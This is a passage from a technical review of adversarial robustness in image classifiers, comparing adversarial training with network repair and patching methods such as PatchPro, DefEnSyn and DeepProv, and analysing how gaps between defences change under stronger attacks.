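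Liu and colleagues tested two ways of relying less on hard images. They started from a fast training method that stores each image's perturbation and improves it with one step in the next epoch. The first change gave less weight to images whose true class had a low probability under attack. The second replaced most of each label with a running average of the network's own outputs under attack. On a WideResNet-34, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.48% with the original method, 46.15% with the first change, and 51.17% with the second.

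The gains were smaller when an already robust network was fine-tuned on extra images for five epochs. Ordinary adversarial training raised the network's accuracy against AutoAttack from 52.01% to 55.49%, and adding similar adjustments for hard images raised it to 56.99%.

Some earlier methods have a similar effect. One gives each image its own training budget, and Liu and colleagues found that hard images tended to get smaller ones. Friendly adversarial training also avoids the strongest examples by stopping the attack soon after it succeeds. In contrast, another method gave extra weight to images that PGD could attack successfully in few steps, and it later proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

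A more recent method, proposed by Luo and colleagues in 2026, estimates whether the background of each image helps the network recognise it, and reduces the background's influence where it misleads. They report a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. This gap can also shrink because training accuracy falls, so robust accuracy on the test set is the better measure of success.

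#### Augmentation with weight averaging

Data augmentation creates varied versions of the training images. Cutout blanks out part of an image, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another. Rice and colleagues found that Cutout and MixUp slowed the decline in robust accuracy but did not beat early stopping. Final accuracy was 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, compared with 53.1% for early stopping.

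Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got better results by combining augmentation with weight averaging. Their average reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs. If the network starts to overfit, the average soon does too, so averaging alone only delays overfitting.

With CutMix, the current weights did not lose robust accuracy late in training. Weight averaging could then combine many versions of the network that were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. On a WideResNet-28-10, CutMix with averaging beat standard cropping with averaging by 3.06 points. On a larger network, CutMix with averaging reached 60.07% robust accuracy without extra data, about 3 points above the previous best.

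MixUp also stopped the decline, but it added only 0.91 points when combined with averaging. Its robust accuracy had peaked at a lower level before averaging. A flat learning curve is therefore not enough, because a method can prevent overfitting by keeping the network from ever fitting the data well.

#### More images

Augmented images stay close to the training images, which limits how much new information they add. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, therefore added images from a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by removing noise. The model learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the method needed no outside data. Robust accuracy reached 63.58%, and adding CutMix-style augmentation raised the best result to 64.20%.

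Real images have a similar effect. With 500,000 extra ones, Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared, even without weight averaging. Rice and colleagues had also seen no severe decline in robust accuracy with extra images, although it varied widely from one epoch to the next. Both studies still used a perturbation budget of 8/255, so training on strong examples causes robust overfitting only if the training set is also small enough for the network to memorise.

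## How do methods that edit or patch a trained network compare with retraining?

Methods that edit or patch a trained network can correct particular adversarial examples quickly, some with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But most of the edited networks fail again under a new attack, as networks do after fixed augmentation. Two newer methods, PatchPro and DefEnSyn, have much higher reported robust accuracy than adversarial training, but the test conditions favored both. In its tests, PatchPro could use the original network's output for the clean image, and the attack on DefEnSyn did not account for its random choices. Adversarial training takes longer and needs many more images, but it has held up in much harder tests.

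### What the methods change

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts repair methods by whether they change the whole model, a layer or a few neurons.

Arachne and CARE repair a network by changing selected weights. Arachne uses gradients to find weights that affect misclassified inputs more than correctly classified ones. It then searches for better values with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score well. CARE estimates how strongly each neuron causes the unwanted behaviour, then searches for new weights for the most influential neurons. For both methods, the only evidence that a repair works is the network's performance on test inputs.

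Provable repair methods solve for a change to the network that satisfies a list of constraints. PRDNN and APRNN use linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Linear programming suits networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, because such a network is linear wherever the same units are active. If the network is linear over a box of inputs and the right class scores highest at every corner, it also scores highest everywhere inside. The repair therefore needs only one constraint per corner to cover the infinitely many inputs in the box.

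The number of corners of a box doubles with every input value. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, take five inputs, so a box has 32 corners. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box around it has 2^784 corners, a number with 237 digits. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* that this makes the approach impractical for a whole neighbourhood of an image. PRDNN and APRNN can still repair a list of individual images, but the guarantee then covers only those images.

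REASSURE leaves the original weights unchanged. It adds a small patch network for the linear region that contains a failing input, and a support network that confines the patch to that region. The neighbourhood of one image can contain many linear regions, so a patch for one adversarial example may not fix another nearby.

### How PatchPro builds a repair

Chi and colleagues designed PatchPro to cover the whole neighbourhood without counting corners. It starts with images x₁ to xₙ for which PGD has found an adversarial example within an L∞ radius r, and trains a separate patch Pᵢ for each. The repaired network F adds the patch's output to that of the original network N:

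F(x) = N(x) + Pᵢ(x), if every value of x is within r of the same value in xᵢ

The check on the right is the indicator. If an input falls into several neighbourhoods, the network adds all their patches. Each patch is normally a single linear layer, and PatchPro trains it as follows:

1. A verification tool called DeepPoly computes, for each wrong class j, a linear function α·x + β that is never smaller than F_j(x) − F_y(x), the lead of class j over the true class y, anywhere in the neighbourhood.
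2. PatchPro finds the largest value of this function in the neighbourhood, which is α·xᵢ + β plus r times the sum of the absolute values of α.
3. It adds up these largest values for all wrong classes, counting negative ones as zero. The total is the loss.
4. It adjusts the patch's weights by gradient descent. If the loss reaches zero, no change within r can cause a misclassification.
5. If the loss is still positive after ten rounds, it cuts the worst neighbourhoods in half along one input value and trains again, since DeepPoly's bounds are tighter on smaller boxes.

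Step 2 uses the same arithmetic as FGSM, but FGSM's linear function may be too high or too low, whereas DeepPoly's is never too low. Adversarial training therefore minimises a value that may be below the true worst case, while PatchPro minimises one that may be above it. As a result, PatchPro may keep repairing a network that is already safe, but it can't treat an unsafe neighbourhood as repaired.

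In the four-input linear classifier from the first section, the clean input scores 0.3 for class A and the absolute weights sum to 5. With r = 0.1, class B's lead is −0.3 at the clean input and at most −0.3 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.2 in the neighbourhood, so the loss is 0.2. A patch that adds 0.25 to class A's score reduces the largest lead to −0.05 and the loss to zero. The patch contains no information about how A and B differ. It works because every input in the neighbourhood should get the same label, so adding a large enough constant to that label's score is always a valid repair.

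When an image lies outside all the neighbourhoods, it has no patch of its own, so PatchPro applies every patch trained for the label that the original network gives the clean image. It keeps the same patches for all changed versions of the image.

DeepPoly's bounds become too loose on deep networks. For CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, PatchPro therefore gives its patches the penultimate layer's output as input. It runs PGD and FGSM on each image and records the lowest and highest value that each feature in that output reaches. A different attack may push a feature outside that range, so the repair is not guaranteed on these datasets.

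### PatchPro's results against other repairs and adversarial training

Chi and colleagues gave each method between 50 and 1,000 adversarial examples to repair. Their adversarial-training baseline was TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output within the budget. On a small convolutional MNIST network, TRADES took about 6 seconds for 50 images and 80 seconds for 1,000, so it seems to have trained only on these images, not on the full training set.

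The table shows results for that network with 200 images and a radius of 0.1. The second column covers ten more adversarial examples near each image, which did not depend on the repair. AutoAttack ran on the repaired networks.

| Method | Stored examples repaired | Further examples near the same images | Same images under AutoAttack | Test images under AutoAttack | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
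|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| PRDNN | 100.0% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2 |
| APRNN | 100.0% | 46.1% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0.3 |
| REASSURE | 100.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 96.5% | 62.0% | 53.3% | 0.4 |
| PatchPro | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.0 |

The three older provable methods repaired every stored example, yet AutoAttack found new errors near almost all of the same images, so their guarantees must have covered much less than the whole neighbourhood of each image. The network repaired with PRDNN also classified most of the further examples correctly, so the repair would have looked successful if the attack had not been rerun. Thakur and colleagues had found the same gap between results on stored examples and results under a new attack after retraining on stored Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool examples.

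Adding repairs sometimes made the rest of the network easier to attack. At a radius of 0.05, PRDNN's robust accuracy on the test set was 37.5% after 50 repairs and 4.3% after 500.

TRADES did much better than the weight edits at a radius of 0.1. It repaired over 90% of the stored examples at every sample size, and its robust accuracy on the test set rose from 44.9% with 50 images to 67.8% with 1,000. But at a radius of 0.3, it repaired almost none of the stored examples, while PatchPro repaired all of them.

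This failure is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. At 0.3, the TRADES network lost less than one point of clean accuracy, so it had apparently learned almost nothing from the attacked images. On a smaller, fully connected network, TRADES instead reduced clean accuracy by 86.8 points in most settings, and robust accuracy stayed at 9.8%, as one would expect from a network that gives every digit the same label. Chi and colleagues used default settings for TRADES, which may not suit such small training sets.

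The effect of the small sample is clearer on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255, TRADES repaired 95.8% of the stored examples on VGG19, a convolutional network. Under AutoAttack, the network failed on all 1,000 images and had 2.6% accuracy on the test set. The original TRADES network, trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, has 53.08% accuracy at about the same budget.

APRNN repaired every stored example on the same VGG19, but the network's clean accuracy fell by 82.1 points, from 93.4% to about 11%. A high repair rate therefore doesn't show that the repaired network still classifies clean inputs well.

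On Tiny ImageNet, networks trained with TRADES on 500 or 1,000 images classified 97–100% of those images correctly under AutoAttack, but their robust accuracy on the test set was between 1% and 7%. They had in effect memorised the neighbourhoods of the training images and forgotten much of the original task, with clean accuracy falling by 43 to 65 points. If only a few hundred images are available, PatchPro has an advantage because it can't damage the original weights.

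### What PatchPro needs to know about the input

PatchPro's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.4% for VGG19 and 88.3% for a ResNet-18, equal to the clean accuracy of the original networks. Robust and clean accuracy also matched on both Tiny ImageNet networks. Taken at face value, these results mean that AutoAttack failed on every image that the networks classified correctly when clean.

The match occurs because, in the test, PatchPro uses the clean image to choose patches before the attack begins. If the original network recognises a cat in that image, every chosen patch favours "cat", however the attacker then changes the picture.

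A deployed classifier receives only the changed picture. If the attacker makes the original network classify that picture as a dog, the same rule selects the dog patches, which reinforce the mistake. A defender who had the clean image wouldn't need patches, because returning the original network's answer for that image would give the same robust accuracy. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that PatchPro can choose the wrong patches for a misclassified input, and suggest using a separate detector to recover the right label. They don't test the network on changed images alone.

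Another of their experiments suggests that the results depend heavily on this choice. When a single patch had to serve all the CIFAR-10 images, it repaired only 8–18% of the stored examples, and the network classified at most 8% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. A patch that always favoured one of the ten classes might repair about as many of the stored examples.

The evidence is better for the neighbourhoods that PatchPro has repaired. The indicator can recognise a changed image there without help, because it compares the image with the stored original. On MNIST, the verified loss then guarantees the right label. But a lookup table could give the same guarantee by storing the 1,000 images and returning the stored label for any image within r of one of them. Either method is useful only if almost the same image comes up again, which rarely happens with photographs.

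Provable patches suit ACAS Xu much better, because the region to repair is a range of flight conditions that can be checked from the inputs. Chi and colleagues repaired 35 of these networks that all violated the same safety property. PatchPro corrected every sampled violation, in an average of 21 seconds per network, and changed none of the answers on the 5,000 other test inputs. PRDNN and REASSURE also corrected the listed violations but changed 88.8% and 85.1% of the other answers. ART, which trains the network's own weights on a similar verified loss, changed 5.2%. On the MNIST network in the table, which has 784 inputs, ART reduced clean accuracy by 88.5 points.

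### Short programs between layers

In *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen insert a short program just before the network's last layer. By that point the network has turned the image into a list of 256 to 512 features, and the program overwrites a few of them. For example, one program for CIFAR-10 includes the instruction v₃ = v₁₀₀ + 3.267, which replaces feature 3 with a shifted copy of feature 100. The idea is that attacks change some features much more than others, and many features are correlated, so a stable feature can replace an unstable one.

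Their tool, DefEnSyn, searches for programs as follows:

1. Attack 750 training images on the original network, and store the features of the clean and attacked versions.
2. Sample a million programs of one instruction. Score each by how many clean and attacked images the network classifies correctly with the program in place.
3. Make the features from high-scoring programs more likely to be drawn, and sample a million programs of two instructions. Continue up to ten instructions, or until the scores stop improving.
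4. Keep the 30 best programs that overwrite different sets of features. Each time the network receives an image, pick one of the 30 at random.

The search is fast because the stored features pass only through the program and the last layer. For DeiT, a vision transformer, it took 0.9 hours, compared with 45.2 hours for adversarial training.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested the defence on 10,000 ImageNet images. In the L0 attacks, the budget limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. The table gives robust accuracy:

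| Network | Attack | No defence | Rival defence | DefEnSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Square, L∞, 4/255 | 4.99% | 54.36% (adversarial training) | 76.44% |
| ConvNeXt | Square, L∞, 4/255 | 7.69% | 51.97% (adversarial training) | 77.38% |
| ResNet-18 | Square, L2, 0.5 | 55.97% | 49.61% (added noise) | 70.96% |
| ViT | Square, L2, 0.5 | 54.21% | 62.86% (denoising) | 69.21% |
| ResNet-18 | Sparse-RS, L0 | 6.56% | 34.47% (random removal of pixels) | 65.00% |
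| ResNet-18 | Pixle, L0 | 10.71% | 32.53% (random removal of pixels) | 40.75% |

DefEnSyn also kept DeiT's clean accuracy at 78.77%, compared with 67.23% after adversarial training. All these attacks are black-box.

The benefit depends on the random choice among programs. With a single program, robust accuracy didn't increase on either of the two networks tested. It rose as the set grew and levelled off at about 20 programs. The single-program result fits the results for fixed augmentation, since the search uses adversarial examples made once, against the original network, and an attacker who can query the repaired network finds new ones.

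A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training, in this case a white square in the corner of the image. Unlike an adaptive attack, it stays the same after a repair. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with the trigger rose from 15.89% to 43.06% with a single program, but only to 34.18% with a random choice among 30 programs.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also tested random programs with no search, which separates the effect of randomness from that of the search. On a ResNet-18 under Square at 4/255, clean accuracy dropped to 27.09% with these programs, but robust accuracy was 26.21%, so Square broke only about 3% of the images the network had classified correctly. With DefEnSyn's programs, clean accuracy was 70.83% and robust accuracy was 65.00%, an attack success rate of about 8%. Randomness alone is therefore enough to stop most of Square's attacks, and the search mainly keeps the network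 accurate.

### What an attacker could do about the randomness

The Square attack keeps a change to the image only if it lowers the true class's margin. When each query may run a different program, the margin can change even if the image doesn't, so the attack keeps some useless changes and discards some useful ones.

Averaging over repeated queries reduces this noise. Suppose a useful change lowers the margin by 0.02 on average, while the choice of program varies the margin with a standard deviation of 0.1. An attacker who compares one query before the change with one after it will recognise the improvement about 56% of the time. Averaging 100 queries before and 100 after raises this to about 92%, but it takes 100 times as many queries, which could be a serious obstacle if the service charges for queries or limits them. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who can make enough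 queries could find them.

An attacker with white-box access doesn't need to sample. They could run the image through the early layers once, pass the features through all 30 programs, and follow the gradient of the average margin. This is Expectation over Transformation with a short, known list of cases. Each program overwrites at most ten features, so most of the gradient should remain.

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may not need to fool most of the programs. If an image fools three of the 30, each submission has a 10% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in ten submissions is 65%.

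Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested none of these attacks. DefEnSyn's 22-point lead over adversarial training on DeiT was therefore measured under an attack that random programs are particularly good at disrupting. The adversarially trained network would probably lose accuracy under stronger attacks too, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost about nine points when AutoAttack replaced Square. No similar test has measured how far DefEnSyn's accuracy would fall.

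### Changing activations instead of weights

DeepProv (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) intervenes in a network's activations, the values that neurons produce as the network processes an input. It leaves the weights and layers unchanged.

DeepProv first records which neurons respond to clean and adversarial inputs, and how strongly. A second network learns to tell the two kinds of record apart, and an attribution method identifies the neurons that matter most to its decisions. If a neuron responds only to adversarial inputs, DeepProv sets its activation to zero. It moves other suspicious activations towards their typical value on clean inputs, and setting them exactly to that value worked best in practice. It keeps a change if the gain in adversarial accuracy is larger than the loss in clean accuracy.

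The table shows accuracy before and after repair, when Ben Hmida and colleagues built the repair from the same attack that they used in the test:

| Attack | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, before | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.89% | 73.10% | 11.08% | 64.72% |
| PGD | 3.50% | 74.56% | 3.14% | 63.29% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 40.56% | 62.84% | 4.14% | 26.29% |
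| SPSA | 4.14% | 87.54% | 24.05% | 44.18% |
| Square | 38.43% | 58.30% | 4.14% | 37.57% |
| SIT | 53.33% | 78.68% | 0.78% | 17.65% |

SPSA, Square and SIT are black-box attacks. The SPSA gain on MNIST is uncertain, because the paper also gives a starting accuracy of 13.11% for the same network.

These rows can't be used to rank the attacks by strength. On the unrepaired MNIST network, accuracy was 3.50% under PGD and 40.56% under Auto-PGD, though one would expect Auto-PGD to lower accuracy more at equal budgets. Ben Hmida and colleagues set only an upper limit of 0.3 on ε, so the budgets may have differed.

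How well a repair works against other attacks depends on the attack used to build it. On MNIST, the repair built from FGSM gave 73.84% accuracy under PGD but 40.51% under Square, only two points above the unrepaired network. The repair built from Square gave just 5.90% under PGD, and the one built from SPSA lowered accuracy under Auto-PGD from 40.56% to 25.21%. A defender would have to know the attack in advance to get the figures in the table.

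On the ResNet-18, DeepProv also needed a detector so that it could apply its changes only to inputs that looked adversarial. An adaptive attack would target the detector too. The gains mean little unless the attack is run again on the complete repaired system because, as the other methods in this section show, a network can easily pass a test on examples made before the repair.

Ben Hmida and colleagues compared DeepProv with ARLS, a form of adversarial training. On MNIST under Auto-PGD, accuracy was 79.16% with ARLS, 62.84% with DeepProv and 85.70% with both. On the ResNet-18 under PGD, accuracy was 35.20% with ARLS, 63.29% with DeepProv and 45.20% with both, so DeepProv did worse on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one. Adversarial training may make attacked and clean inputs produce more similar activations, which would leave DeepProv fewer differences to use.

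### Side effects of repairing ordinary errors

Many repair methods aim to correct ordinary mistakes, but they can unintentionally raise or lower a network's robustness. You et al. (International Conference on Software Engineering, 2026) ran 16 methods on up to five networks under the same conditions. On average, methods that retrained the whole model raised accuracy by 0.17% relative to the original, while layer-level methods lowered it by 0.50% and neuron-level methods by 1.01%. No method gave the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct answers.

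The table shows the relative change in attack success rate after repair, so a positive number means the network became easier to attack. UTKFace is a set of face photographs, and CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 with some images in greyscale. A dash means the method did not work on that network.

| Method | MNIST | UTKFace | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10S | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot (whole model) | −69.9% | +6.8% | −67.9% | +1.1% | – |
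| HUDD (whole model) | +7.4% | +4.1% | +7.8% | +8.7% | 0.0% |
| REASSURE (layer) | +10.3% | – | +0.7% | – | – |
| Arachne (neurons) | +3.3% | +1.5% | +5.0% | +2.5% | +1.1% |
| CARE (neurons) | −0.6% | −1.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% | +0.5% |

HUDD retrains the network on images that resemble its typical failures. On CIFAR-10S, it raised accuracy from 65.54% to 68.82%, the largest gain in the study, but also raised the attack success rate by 8.7%. Arachne made all five networks slightly easier to attack without clearly improving their accuracy. CARE had almost no side effects, but it repaired little on the larger networks and corrected no errors on ImageNet.

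Apricot greatly lowered the attack success rate on two networks without training on adversarial examples, but the attack was probably weak. It trains further versions of a network on parts of the training data and moves the original's weights towards those of the versions that get the failing inputs right. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 21%. At ε = 0.031, PGD usually breaks nearly every image on an ordinary network, so 65% is a suspiciously low starting figure. The fall could be a sign of gradient masking, and only a stronger attack would show whether Apricot had made the network more robust.

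## Does the gap between repair methods widen as attacks get stronger?

The gap can widen a lot, but mostly when some networks looked robust only under the weaker attack. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested 35 CIFAR-10 defences with PGD and with a stronger attack. The difference between the best and worst defence grew from 26.5 to 64.9 percentage points, but five defences caused all the growth. Among the other 30, the difference shrank slightly. The gap also closes when an attack is strong enough to defeat every network in the comparison.

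### What the claim requires

No published paper seems to fully make the claim that the gap between repair methods widens as attacks get stronger. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It reports that repaired networks with high accuracy under FGSM did much worse under stronger attacks, and that ordinary adversarial training usually gave better repairs than the alternatives tested. The widening gap is an inference from findings like these, and it also assumes that the worse repairs lose more accuracy under stronger attacks.

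Let the gap be the robust accuracy of method A minus that of method B, with A ahead. If a stronger attack costs A another d_A points and B another d_B points, then

new gap = old gap + d_B − d_A

If method A is more accurate than method B under attack, the gap between them widens only when a stronger attack makes B lose more points than A. If both lose the same share of their accuracy, the gap shrinks. For example, halving accuracies of 60% and 50% reduces the gap from 10 points to 5. The gap also can't exceed A's robust accuracy, so it closes if the attack reduces that accuracy to zero.

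The best argument for the claim is that a less robust network has more images left to lose. Suppose two repaired networks classify every clean image correctly. For network A, the distances from the images to their nearest adversarial examples are spread evenly between 0 and 20/255. For network B, they are spread evenly between 0 and 10/255. A perfect attack would then give these results:

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B | Gap in points |
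|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 5/255 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 10/255 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| 15/255 | 25% | 0% | 25 |
| 20/255 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

B's lower robustness alone is enough to widen the gap until B has no robust images left. Neither network has masked gradients or overfitted to an attack. Chi and colleagues saw the gap between PatchPro and TRADES grow in this way when they raised the radius from 0.1 to 0.3.

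A better search at the same budget can have a similar effect. At 5/255, an attack that finds only half of the existing adversarial examples leaves A with 87.5% and B with 75%, a gap of 12.5 points. An attack that finds all of them doubles the gap to 25 points, the maximum at that budget. This calculation assumes that the weak attack misses the same share of adversarial examples on both networks. On real networks, the share can differ greatly, and the weak attack may then rank the methods in the wrong order.

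### Four defences under a better attack

Liu and colleagues called their attack Adaptive Auto Attack. It makes two changes to ordinary multi-step attacks.

Adaptive direction initialisation changes where the attack starts. Before trying to cause an error, the attack takes a few steps that push the network's logits in a chosen direction. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits, these steps increase

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … 

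with one number w for each class. In the first round, the attack draws these numbers at random between −1 and 1. It then adds up the directions that led to successful attacks and records whether the total for each class is positive or negative. In later rounds, the numbers for the true class and one randomly chosen wrong class follow those signs (for the true class, only most of the time). The other numbers stay random, so the starting points still vary.

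At the start of each round, online statistics-based discarding ranks the images by their margin loss and drops those that seem furthest from a misclassification. With the paper's standard settings, every image gets 25 steps in the first round. By the sixth round, the attack has dropped half of the images and gives the others 50 steps each, so the total number of steps per round is the same. A dropped image counts as robust, so discarding can't make the attack look more successful than it is.

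The paper adds these changes one at a time to an iterative FGSM attack on four CIFAR-10 networks. All four come from variants of adversarial training. RLPE chooses the learning rate by a rule from control theory, and its network also trained on extra unlabelled images. Self-adaptive training mixes the network's own predictions into the labels. OAAT, or oracle-aligned adversarial training, aims at robustness to larger changes. Feature Scatter builds its training examples by moving the features of attacked images away from those of clean ones. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent:

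| Attack | RLPE | Self-adaptive | OAAT | Feature Scatter | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 60.77 | 54.38 | 51.74 | 55.00 | 9.03 |
| With adaptive starts | 59.66 | 53.36 | 51.09 | 38.24 | 21.42 |
| With adaptive starts and discarding | 59.50 | 53.24 | 51.01 | 36.70 | 22.80 |

Feature Scatter loses 18.3 points and drops from second best to worst, while the other three methods lose between 0.7 and 1.3. Without Feature Scatter, the gap between the best and worst methods would have shrunk from 9.0 to 8.5 points.

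Every attack in this experiment had 500 iterations per image, so the extra strength didn't come from more computation. Most of it came from the starting points. PGD with random starts in pixel space left Feature Scatter at 52.98%, while a version that started by pushing the logits in random directions left it at 38.56%, even without the two new changes.

The original order was also a poor ranking of the training methods, because the networks differed in size. OAAT's final 51.01% nearly matches the paper's result for a ResNet-18 trained with OAAT. On a WideResNet-34-10, OAAT kept 57.98%, while self-adaptive training kept 53.20% on a network of the same size.

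### The other defences

The larger comparison gave PGD 100 iterations per image. Five of the 35 CIFAR-10 networks lost more than six points when Liu and colleagues replaced PGD with Adaptive Auto Attack:

| Defence | PGD | Adaptive Auto Attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold regularisation | 52.77% | 0.89% | 51.9 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 36.21% | 30.5 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 56.04% | 34.00% | 22.0 |
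| Feature Scatter | 54.63% | 36.31% | 18.3 |
| MMA (margin maximisation) | 47.78% | 41.27% | 6.5 |

The network trained with adversarial interpolation was only 0.03 points behind the best of the 35 under PGD, but it ranked 33rd under the stronger attack. Someone choosing among these networks by PGD score could therefore have picked one of the least robust to the stronger attack.

The other 30 networks lost between 0.4 and 3.0 points. The best of them led the worst by 26.5 points under PGD and by 26.0 under the stronger attack. The 12 CIFAR-100 networks in the study included no similar failures, and the gap between best and worst also shrank, from 18.5 to 18.0 points. PGD had already found nearly all the adversarial examples on these networks, so the stronger attack found few more.

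The number of outliers also depends on the weaker attack. PGD used a margin loss in this comparison. If it had used cross-entropy, the network by Atzmon and colleagues would have been another large outlier.

Making attacks stronger than AutoAttack barely changes the gaps. Adaptive Auto Attack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 points more than AutoAttack on average, and used about a tenth as many forward passes. The difference between the most and least robust of the 35 networks was 64.5 points under AutoAttack and 64.9 under Adaptive Auto Attack.

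### Several repairs of the same network

Those 35 defences used different networks, and some used extra data. Ghamizi and colleagues came closer to testing repair methods because they fine-tuned each of six existing CIFAR-10 networks in several ways for 40 epochs. One network was undefended, and the other five had already undergone adversarial training.

Ghamizi and colleagues examined methods from software testing that choose inputs likely to expose errors. Neuron coverage favours inputs that activate many different neurons, and DeepGini favours inputs on which the network spreads its probability over several classes. They fine-tuned on the selected images together with ten-step PGD examples made from them, and compared the results with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning.

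The table shows how many percentage points ordinary adversarial fine-tuning leads by, with a budget of 8/255 throughout. It identifies each original network by its first author's name.

| Starting network | Lead over neuron coverage: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Lead over DeepGini: FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.0 | 16.2 | 12.8 | 6.0 | 20.7 | 16.5 |
| Engstrom | 7.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
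| Carmon | 8.4 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Rebuffi | 10.9 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Gowal, 28 layers | 2.7 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Gowal, 70 layers | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 | −1.4 |

The undefended network best fits the claim that the gap widens as attacks get stronger. Ordinary fine-tuning and neuron coverage score 68.9% and 67.9% under FGSM, but 36.6% and 23.8% under AutoAttack. But the gap on this network peaks under PGD and then narrows. On four of the five other networks, the gap between the two methods is smaller under AutoAttack than under FGSM.

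Ghamizi and colleagues also tested two other selection measures, one based on unusual activations and one on the loss. Across all four measures and six networks, ordinary fine-tuning's lead was larger under AutoAttack than under FGSM in only eight of 24 cases, and in one of those eight by just 0.2 points.

The PGD results for the undefended network are suspicious. After ordinary fine-tuning, it kept 85.0% accuracy under PGD but only 68.9% under FGSM, although a multi-step attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a single-step one. PGD was capable of fooling this network, since it had reduced its accuracy to zero before the repair. Fine-tuning may have masked the gradients, in which case the 16.2-point gap between repair methods under PGD is weak evidence of a difference in robustness.

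A stronger attack can also change whether the repair seems to have helped. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD on all five networks that were already robust, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack on four of them. On the Rebuffi network, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.7% under FGSM but fell from 66.6% to 54.5% under AutoAttack. The other three losses, between 1.2 and 1.7 points, are too small to be good evidence of a real drop, because the study describes testing on 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.5 points, and its figures before repair seem to come from the full test set.

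### More recent comparisons

Recent papers on repair rarely compare several methods under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. You et al., for example, report only one attack success rate for each method and network. Results under several attacks are easier to find in studies of training methods. In *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024), robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM or PGD, and the paper's own method outperformed the others under AutoAttack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

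In the MNIST results of Ben Hmida and colleagues, DeepProv combined with adversarial training led DeepProv alone by 18.9 points under FGSM, 17.5 under PGD and 22.9 under Auto-PGD. This comparison is rough because each figure is for a different repaired network, and the budgets may have differed.

In a 2026 result, however, the gap narrowed. The module that Gonçalves and colleagues added to a robust CIFAR-10 network lost about two thirds of its lead when the stronger AutoAttack replaced PGD.

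### When every network fails

The clearest evidence against a general widening comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2025 comparison of 326 ImageNet models. Its main robustness score combines accuracy under FGSM and PGD. It divides each by clean accuracy and takes the geometric mean, so a model that keeps half of its accuracy under FGSM and an eighth under PGD scores 0.25. The study then repeated its comparisons with AutoAttack, which pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 0.1:

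| Compared with ordinary supervised training | FGSM and PGD score | Gap | AutoAttack score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training for 600 epochs | 0.12 and 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning | 0.16 and 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 and 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Semi-supervised training | 0.13 and 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.12 and 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.04 and 0.68 | 0.64 |

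Each row uses a different set of models, so the scores for ordinary training vary. Across the whole collection, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Differences that had looked substantial mostly disappeared because none of the methods had given the models much real robustness.

Adversarial training is the exception, and its lead grew. How much it grew is uncertain, because the adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under the weaker attacks. AutoAttack probably had a smaller perturbation limit, since the weaker attacks used 8/255 and ImageNet tests often use 4/255. If so, the other models collapsed even though the perturbations were smaller.

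The weaker test may also have made some models look more robust than they are. As written in the paper, the PGD formula makes each step as long as the whole perturbation budget, so the attack can jump back and forth past the adversarial examples.

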